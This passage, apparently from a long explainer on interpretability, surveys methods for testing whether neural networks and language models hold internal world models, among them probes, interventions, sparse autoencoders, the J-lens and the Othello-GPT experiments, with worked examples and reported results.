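So no linear function of the letters gives the cell. No function of the letter counts gives it either, because RRRL and LRRR have the same counts but end in different cells, 3 and 4. If a linear probe reads the exact cell from the activations, even for new strings, the network has computed something that no linear probe could have read from the letters.

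An approximate reading would not be enough. For the sixteen four-move strings, the best linear function of the letters is

2 + 0.625(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 0.875x₄

and it explains 91 percent of the variance in the final cell. It gives 3.5 for LRRR and 4.75 for RRRR, when both should be 4, but it is right about the general trend. A probe of the string reader's activations with an R² of 0.9 would sound impressive and would do no better than the raw letters.

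The comparison can also be unfair if Z has many more dimensions than X, because a linear function of Z then has more weights to adjust. In that case, Li and colleagues suggest also replacing f₁ with a random function from X to Z and training a new probe on its output. If that probe fails, f₁ has probably done something nontrivial.

The statistics of text can reflect a surprising amount about the world. Places in the same region share languages, weather and institutions, so their names tend to appear near the same words. Li and colleagues note that simple linear summaries of which words appear together roughly capture gender distinctions and the relation between countries and their capitals. A probe might therefore succeed on a language model only because the network has carried over these statistics from the text.

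Barenholtz tested how well word co-occurrence statistics alone can predict where places are. He used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, and averaged the vectors of the words in each place name. No network processed the names. From these averages, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places around the world with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Probes of the language model Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 on the same dataset. One reason the static vectors predict location is that the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western ones are closer to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". An R² of about 0.5 is therefore not evidence of an internal map. Llama's higher score still needs explaining, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models.

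Li and colleagues' other example involves systems that change over time. Suppose a network receives a series of angles from a swinging pendulum and learns to predict the next one. A probe then finds the pendulum's speed in the network's activations. The speed is roughly the difference between two successive angles divided by the time between them. That is a linear function of the input, so finding it doesn't show that the network has discovered a hidden quantity.

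A theorem by Floris Takens generalises the point. If a system's state has n dimensions, under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity contains a smooth, one-to-one copy of that state. The pendulum's state has two dimensions, angle and speed, so five successive angles are enough. A network whose activations contain such a copy may have done little more than store its recent inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear function can read the original state from the window, so it is still worth running the same linear probe on the raw measurements.

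The probe can raise a similar difficulty. For one model that takes pixels as input, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* also uses a nonlinear probe that receives three successive latent vectors. This probe could compute speed by comparing positions across the vectors, even if no single vector encoded it.

### When the output requires the model

Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the output. If a network is trained to label reviews as positive or negative, we should expect to find sentiment in its activations just before it answers. Finding sentiment is more interesting in the review network that was trained only to predict characters.

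For the string reader, the cell number is emergent, because the output "no" doesn't distinguish cells 0, 1, 2 and 3. Whether the walker is in cell 4 is not emergent, because the output already gives that. This sense of "emergent" is unrelated to another common one, in which an ability appears suddenly during training.

### Interventions

A network may also contain a world model that has no effect on what it does. Li and colleagues imagine activations split into two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ contains the model but the later layers read only Z₂. A probe of Z₁ would succeed without revealing anything about how the network reaches its answers. To find out whether the network uses the model, researchers have to change the model and check whether the network's output changes.

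After the string RRRL, the walker is in cell 3 and the right answer is "no". An experimenter can edit the activations so that the probe reads 4. With a linear probe, the smallest such edit adds w/‖w‖² to z, which raises the reading by exactly 1. Another option is to add the mean activation for cell 4 minus the mean for cell 3. The later layers then run as usual. If the answer depends on the cell the probe reads, it should change to "yes".

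Further edits can check whether the effect is specific. Changing the reading from cell 1 to cell 2 should leave the answer at "no". A random edit of the same size as the original edit should also leave it at "no"; if it doesn't, any disturbance might be flipping the answer. If the network processes one letter at a time and carries its state forward, the experimenter can also intervene partway through a string. After LR, the walker is in cell 2. If an edit changes the reading to cell 3 and the network then processes another R, the answer should be "yes", although the string LRR ends in cell 3.

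Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, A. In symbols, there are functions h from Y to A and φ₂ from M to A such that

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The aspect A must vary from one input to another, or a model of anything would pass the test. Radford and colleagues tested the sentiment neuron, for which A is the sentiment of the generated text, by fixing the neuron's value. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed it at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1.

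The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so this world model is causal but not *causally complete*. A causally complete model determines the whole output, which means φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z). The string reader could have a complete model, because the cell fully determines the yes-or-no answer. Li and colleagues think that networks trained on small artificial tasks may have complete world models, but they doubt that anyone will ever find one in ChatGPT.

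A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The probe may have found a direction that is only correlated with the one the later layers use, or the edit may have missed a copy of the information in another layer.

Li and colleagues call a model *local* if the conditions hold only for a restricted set of world states, W′. For example, a string reader trained on strings of up to ten moves might track the cell correctly on those strings but not on longer ones. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

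### Maps, orreries and simulators

All these conditions concern the state of the world, not how actions would change it. Li and colleagues left actions out because they wanted a minimal definition that researchers could test with existing methods. They think tests for whether a network runs some kind of hidden simulation would be extremely useful but need separate work, which could build on the criteria for states.

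On the spectrum that Mitchell borrowed from Andreas, they have defined a map. Andreas thinks a map counts as a model because people can use it to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how many Earths would fit inside Jupiter's red spot. An orrery has its orbits built into its gears, so finding out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places would mean taking it apart and rebuilding it. A simulator needs no rebuilding, but it needs far more computation and a detailed description of the starting conditions.

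In 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries when they generate text in the ordinary way. He thought they might rank higher when they use tools or write out intermediate steps. One piece of evidence was that researchers could edit a model's activations so that it treated Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, without updating what the model represented about Google. Andreas compared this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else, so that the map no longer fits together.

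### Structural correspondence

Philosophers similarly ask what makes an inner structure represent something. Craik's answer in 1943 was that it has a "similar relation-structure" to the thing it represents. Philosophers now speak of a structural correspondence, a matching of internal states to things in the world in which relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In the string reader, for example, the activations for neighbouring cells might be close together and those for cells 0 and 4 far apart.

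Li and colleagues' definition doesn't require a network's inner layout to resemble what it represents. Suppose the string reader has five neurons, and each switches on for a different cell of the corridor. A linear probe with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 reads the cell number exactly, so by this definition the network represents which cell the walker is in. But any two of the five activation patterns are equally far apart, so the distances between them don't mirror distances in the corridor.

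Correspondence alone is also too easy to find. Shea (2014) argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that a correspondence can help determine what a system represents only if the system uses it. Williams (2025) applies this idea to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* and divides it into two requirements.

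The first requirement, causal sensitivity, is that later processing responds to the internal relations. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Their colours might happen to mirror some pattern in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the colours. The second requirement, success relevance, is that the system does better at its task because the correspondence holds. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain why the frog catches flies.

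Li and colleagues' causal condition is close to the first requirement, though Williams wants evidence that the network responds to relations between activations, not just to single ones. He gives an example from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that adding the same vector inside a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so the mechanism can't be the full explanation.

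Success relevance is harder to show for a language model, because facts about the world and patterns in text usually agree. A model's internal arrangement of countries and capitals might match the real relations only because it matches which words occur together. Williams proposes looking at cases where the two differ, such as "Australia", which may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could change the model's activations to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves its answers more.

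In his view, a model's training determines which answers count as better. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard the news. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because most people would still write that. For a model also trained to give correct answers, "Warsaw" would now be a failure.

Williams reports one experiment that partly meets his test. Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models. When they pushed a city's activations away from its true coordinates, the models got worse at naming its country. But they didn't do the same with word statistics, so the experiment doesn't show which correspondence the models were using.

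### Tests of behaviour alone

One can also define a world model without looking inside the network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for worlds with a finite number of states, using the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the theory of computation. In the corridor, this means that two strings lead to the same cell exactly when every possible continuation has the same correct answer after both.

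Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests, which they call compression and distinction. A model passes the first if it treats strings that lead to the same state alike, and the second if it tells apart strings that lead to different states. The strings LLRR and RL both lead to cell 2, but the rule "yes if the string ends in RR" gives "yes" for LLRR and "no" for RL, so it fails the compression test. To check that the string reader distinguishes cells 0 and 1, a tester can add RRR, which takes the walker from cell 0 to cell 3 but from cell 1 to cell 4. The correct answer is "yes" only in the second case. Similar continuations separate every pair of cells, so a tester can establish that a system distinguishes all five without examining its activations.

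The case for this approach is that it measures what users depend on and doesn't require choosing a layer, a probe or a control task. It also covers networks that might store the state in a form no linear probe can read.

Li and colleagues object that perfect behaviour can come from a lookup table. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves, and they think it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They also argue that it often matters most whether a system will keep working outside the tested situations, and that this depends on how the system works.

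The objection is strongest for small worlds. The corridor's table of 2,047 entries would grow to about 2.1 million if it had to cover strings of up to twenty moves instead of ten. If a small network answers correctly on long strings that were not in its training data, it is unlikely to be using a lookup table. But behavioural tests like this can't show where the network stores the cell or how to change it.

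Behavioural failures are ambiguous too. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that poor test results alone do not show that a model lacks a robust world model. Researchers would also need either evidence from inside the network or an argument that the test brought out everything the model can do. A string reader might track the cell correctly and still give wrong answers because its last layer decodes the cell incorrectly. Li and colleagues cite a similar real case, the Othello network, whose activations contain the state of the board although many of its predictions rely on brittle shortcuts.

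## What concepts have been found inside language models?

Researchers have found patterns inside language models that correspond to colours, places, dates, days of the week, and the difference between an unlikely event and an impossible one. To count as a concept, a pattern should respond to the same property across different wordings, and editing the pattern should change the model's output correspondingly. For example, a pattern for "capital city" should be active for "the seat of the French government", but not for the capital a company raises from investors.

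Having the concept of a capital city is different from believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The false claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" involves the same concept, and a model could represent it equally well in both cases. Beliefs are about whole claims, which are true or false. Since a concept alone is neither, finding one in a model doesn't show which claims the model treats as true.

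### Features and superposition

In interpretability research, a feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept or property. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 4,096 activations could represent only 4,096 features, which seems far too few for everything a language model can write about. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features by using directions that aren't all at right angles to each other.

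Suppose a layer has only two activations but stores three features. Their directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the activation vector is d₁. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later layer that ignores negative values recovers the correct strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the vector is d₁ + d₂ and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both features appear at half strength because they interfere with each other. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once. With thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, so any two features interfere less.

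The example also shows why single neurons are often hard to interpret. With three features and two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate overlapping features without any labels. Researchers use it as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation vector, x, at one layer for each token.
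2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with every column of W_d fixed at length 1.
5. They read the texts in which each feature is strongest, give it a label, and edit it to see how the output changes.

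The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. If the columns of W_d did not have a fixed length, training could lower this penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. For a single feature with true strength a and estimated strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, the autoencoder misses the feature altogether. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising their sum.

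In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but about 65 percent of them were never active in a large sample of text. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When they fixed this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

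A sparse autoencoder always produces a list of features, even if the language model doesn't divide things up that way. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data with different random starting weights. For one with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features reappeared in another run. In the same year, a Google DeepMind team found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. An autoencoder's full list of features is not an inventory of the model's concepts, although individual features can still pass an intervention test.

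### Days on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. If a model numbered the days of the week from 0 to 6 along a line, Sunday would be as far as possible from Monday, the next day. Compass bearings have the same problem, since 359 degrees is close to 1 degree. A circle solves it by placing day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Adding two days is then a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. Both the cosine and the sine are necessary because, with Monday as day 0, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, 0.62, and differ only in their sine.

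Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found such circles for days of the week and months by grouping related features from sparse autoencoders. They also edited positions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the models used the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. An autoencoder might represent the days as seven separate features without showing that they form a circle.

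The circle may come from simple patterns in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) attributes it to how often two months appear together, which depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these frequencies, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves, which together trace a circle. By the same argument, historical dates should lie along an open curve and places on a curved sheet. The proofs apply to simple word-embedding models, but the predictions also held for larger language models.

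### Colours, places and dates

Colour was an early test of whether text alone can teach a model about something people learn by seeing. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The study did not test whether the models used this structure.

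In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks through the Llama-2 models. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name or headline to predict its coordinates or date. The probes were more accurate on larger models, and nonlinear probes were hardly more accurate than linear ones. Asking the model for the coordinates made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably less accurate.

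Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score well even if the model did not itself represent latitude. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country and represents nothing else about location. A probe could still predict latitude well by giving each country's feature a weight equal to the country's latitude, but the geography would then be in the probe rather than the model. The string reader with one neuron per cell was similar, since the probe's weights of 0 to 4 put the cells in order.

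To check, they left whole countries, centuries or other blocks out of the probe's training data. A probe that had only learned a weight for each country would have no useful weight for a new one. They measured the error as the share of other items whose predicted positions were closer to an item's true position than its own prediction was. Guessing at random gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the largest model, the results were:

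| Dataset | R² | Block left out | Error with block included | Error with block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

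The probes could place people in time almost as well when the people's century was left out of the probes' training data. When a country was left out, the error more than doubled but stayed well below chance. For places in these countries, the probes tended to get the direction right but not the absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models represent location itself, because features for larger regions that span several countries could also explain the result.

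Barenholtz's static word vectors locate places roughly without any language model, which raises a further question about how much of this result comes from word associations. Barenholtz found that language models do better mostly at putting places in the right country and historical figures in the right century. They were not much better at the finer ordering within a country or century, which a map or timeline would add. Part of their remaining advantage came from identifying which person or place a name refers to. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, which remove ambiguity about names, matched the language models Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

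One reply is that a map learned from word statistics is still a map. If how often two place names appear together reflects the distance between the places, as *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* argues, those statistics explain where the map came from. But the model then has to do little to obtain it, which weakens the claim that the map is learned in Li and colleagues' sense.

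Another reply is that models use these representations, as Chen and colleagues' edits to cities' coordinates suggest. But the task they tested was naming a city's country, which requires only country-level information, not the finer map that Barenholtz doubts. There is good evidence that models represent roughly where and when things are, but weaker evidence that they represent a detailed map.

### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

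A model of the world should also represent what could happen in it. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, sorted events into four groups: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday, which makes no sense). Earlier researchers had found that the probability a model assigns to a sentence is an unreliable guide to these groups, since word choice and many other things also affect it.

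Lepori and colleagues therefore looked at activations. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in a detail that put them in different groups, such as baking a cake inside a freezer or inside a sigh. For each pair of groups, they computed a difference-in-means direction from the activations at the sentences' final full stops. They classified a new pair by checking which sentence's activation lay further along that direction.

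They tested the directions on three other datasets with different kinds of impossibility and nonsense. Some pairs of sentences used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so word choice alone could not distinguish them. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions distinguished every pair of groups tested at least as well as sentence probability did. Results for smaller models were much less clear. The directions also separated finer categories in larger models, in later layers and later in training. They separated nonsense from the other categories first, and the improbable from the impossible last.

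They then used a sentence's positions along three of these directions to predict how people would classify it. The table shows five examples from a dataset in which adults judged whether events were possible, with predictions based on the model Gemma-2-9B.

| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
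| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The directions gave the intermediate case an intermediate score, while sentence probability hardly distinguished the five events. Across the datasets, the directions were also the best predictor of which sentences people would disagree about. The evidence that models use these directions is weaker than the evidence that the directions exist, because Lepori and colleagues report only preliminary evidence that editing along them changes what a model writes.

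Plausibility is closer to a judgement about the world than colour or location is, but judging that something is possible, such as someone staying awake for five days, is different from believing that it has happened.

### Concepts a model can put into words

A concept can affect a model's output even if the model can't report it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool for finding the concepts that Anthropic's Claude models can put into words. The tool, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction at each layer for every token in the vocabulary. On average, adding a little of that direction to the activations makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text.

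To find these directions, they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first affects the second. The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts, so that effects peculiar to one context mostly cancel out. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores gives one direction per token. Combinations of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space.

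One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

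The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the "spider" direction just contains some of the direction for "8". Swapping the middle step worked best at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model represents the spider before it computes the number of legs.

They then found directions for the same kinds of concepts by averaging activations instead of using the lens, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They swapped each part separately in two tasks. In one, the model had to choose and name an item from a category, such as sports, and in the other it had to answer two-step questions.

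| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | New answer to the two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

In the naming task, only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a typical concept direction was inside the J-space, compared with 10 to 15 percent in the two-step task. The part outside the J-space also had most of its effect through the J-space. When the researchers kept the relevant J-space content fixed, the outside part's success rate on two-step questions fell from 28 to 6 percent. A probe can therefore read a concept mainly from activations that have little to do with whether the model can report it.

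Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. In another test, the model had to break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires tracking the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46 and numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but had no effect on where it broke lines. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the model may use information for one task and make it available for report only when a question calls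 for it.

The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see several close parallels between the models and the brain but also major differences, such as the models' lack of the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace.

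Nanda and two junior researchers tried to repeat the main experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model named, and some of the multilingual results replicated. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks this may be due to his team's mistakes or the weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so for Qwen he couldn't rule out that the two directions simply overlap. He is still persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and regards the lens as a rough way of reading it. He expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the lens does, but also many more unimportant ones and more noise.

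The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, appears as two separate words, and some concepts may not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the model has connected them, and "Sydney", "capital" and "Australia" could all appear whether the model was treating Sydney as the capital or rejecting the idea that it is.

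## Do language models keep track of a changing situation?

A model that represents "Sydney", "capital" and "Australia" still has to represent how they are connected. A story makes this harder, because the connections change from one sentence to the next. State tracking means updating a representation of a situation as the text describes such changes. This story has three people and two objects:

| Sentence | Ana has | Ben has | Carla has |
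|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has a key and Ben has a map. | key | map | nothing |
| Ana gives the key to Ben. | nothing | key, map | nothing |
| Ben gives the map to Carla. | nothing | key | map |
| Ben gives Ana everything he is holding. | key | nothing | map |

To answer "Who has the key?" at any point, a reader must keep track of who holds each object as it changes hands. A system that only linked words appearing in the same sentence would connect the key with both Ana and Ben. Some changes are also unstated, such as Ana having nothing after the second sentence.

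After the first three sentences, a model could work out who has the key by checking who ended up with it in the last sentence that names it. The fourth sentence moves the key without naming it, so this shortcut then gives the wrong answer, Ben.

A language model could keep a running record like the table, or it could collect the relevant sentences only after the question arrives. Both methods can produce correct answers, so researchers have to examine the activations to tell which one a model uses.

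### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such records in BART and T5, two general language models that are now mainly of historical interest. Each has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. After pretraining on ordinary text, the models received further training in one of two small domains:

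- **Alchemy.** The text lists the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions that people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing them. The model predicts the next instruction.
- **TextWorld.** A program generates text adventures in which a player opens chests, picks up keys and so on. The model predicts the next action and the game's response.

The probe used a linear function to classify a claim, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", as true or false at the end of the text. Its inputs were the claim and the encoder's activations at the words that mention the beaker. In TextWorld, it could also classify a claim as "unknown", since a player may not yet have found out which key fits a door.

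The table shows how often the probe got every claim about a single item right, and how often it did so for the whole situation. In TextWorld, an item is an object or a pair of objects.

| Source of the answers | Alchemy: one beaker | Alchemy: all beakers | TextWorld: one item | TextWorld: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, with further training | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5, pretraining only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
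| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guessing the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The 75.5 percent for single beakers is only 12.8 points above the 62.7 percent that comes from assuming nothing has changed. The results for whole situations are better evidence that the models register changes, but they also show how incomplete the models' record is. Most of the information came from pretraining on general text.

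In Alchemy, a beaker's final contents were readable from the activations at the words that first described that beaker, especially the colour word, but hardly at all from those at another beaker's description. Later instructions can affect the activations at earlier words because the encoder reads the whole text at once.

To test whether the models used this information, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts in which the beakers started with the same contents. The first text emptied beaker 1 and the second emptied beaker 2. They took the activations for the first text and replaced those at the description of beaker 2 with the ones from the second text. The edited activations should represent both beakers as empty, a situation neither text described. T5's next instruction was then consistent with two empty beakers 75 percent of the time, compared with 38 and 29 percent for the unedited texts.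 For BART, the figure was 58 percent, compared with 20 and 16 percent.

These edits show that the models' output depends on the stored contents, but they do not show whether the models' mistakes come from errors in the record or from later processing. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions instead of with probes, and reached the more sceptical conclusion that they either do not capture the state of the world or do not use it.

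### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer that starts from random weights and learns only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. BART and T5 had already been trained on a great deal of text about chests and keys, and the Alchemy texts began with a description of every beaker. Othello-GPT had no earlier training, and its move lists do not describe the starting board.

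Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Each token in the training data names the square where a player put a disc, such as C5. The data doesn't include the colour of any disc, which discs have changed colour, or the fact that C4 and C5 are neighbours.

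After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

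They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe of the main network was wrong for at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, while a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was wrong for only 1.7 percent. The nonlinear probe might have worked out the board from the moves by itself, but the same kind of probe was wrong for at least 25 percent of squares when it read a network with random weights, so training had made the board much easier to read. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

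For the edits, they chose a square and a new colour for it, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported that colour:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, L is the probe's error when the target is the altered board, and α is the size of each adjustment. This is the procedure used to train a network, except that it changes the activations instead of the weights. They repeated the edit from the fourth layer onwards, because later layers also receive information from before the edit.

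For an altered board with N legal moves, the researchers looked at the network's N most probable moves and counted an error for every illegal move included and every legal move left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network can't have seen it in training. The average there was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. A network that had only memorised which moves tend to follow which would not be expected to predict legal moves on an impossible board.

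This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, but Othello-GPT was trained on only one game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the investigation with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, which could be matched to the real board without supervision with up to 99 percent accuracy. This makes the original finding less likely to be peculiar to one design. But these models were also trained on Othello games, so the result doesn't show what a general model represents when it reads an ordinary story.

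### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can read the board from the same Othello network after all, if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". "Mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
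|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels suit the task better because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my discs" and "your discs". With "black" and "white", the network would need one version of the rule for odd-numbered moves and another for even-numbered ones.

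A little algebra shows why the first linear probe failed. Let r be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when r and t are equal. Suppose a network has one direction for r and one for t. A linear probe for colour computes a score, ar + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

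| r | t | Colour | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black | a + b + c > 0 |
| −1 | −1 | Black | −a − b + c > 0 |
| 1 | −1 | White | a − b + c < 0 |
| −1 | 1 | White | −a + b + c < 0 |

Adding the first two requirements gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies them all, even though the network represents everything needed to work out the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can combine r and t correctly. The linear colour probe probably reached 75 percent because empty squares are easy to recognise, since each move identifies the square it fills.

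The new labels also made edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer, without repeated adjustments. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as with the earlier method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the network may represent it using a different concept from the one the researcher probed for. People looking at a board naturally label the pieces "black" and "white", and Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They also give the example of a network that computes gravity, which might store the square of the distance between two objects because the formula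 uses the square. A researcher probing for the distance itself would conclude that the representation is nonlinear, even though the network represents the square linearly.

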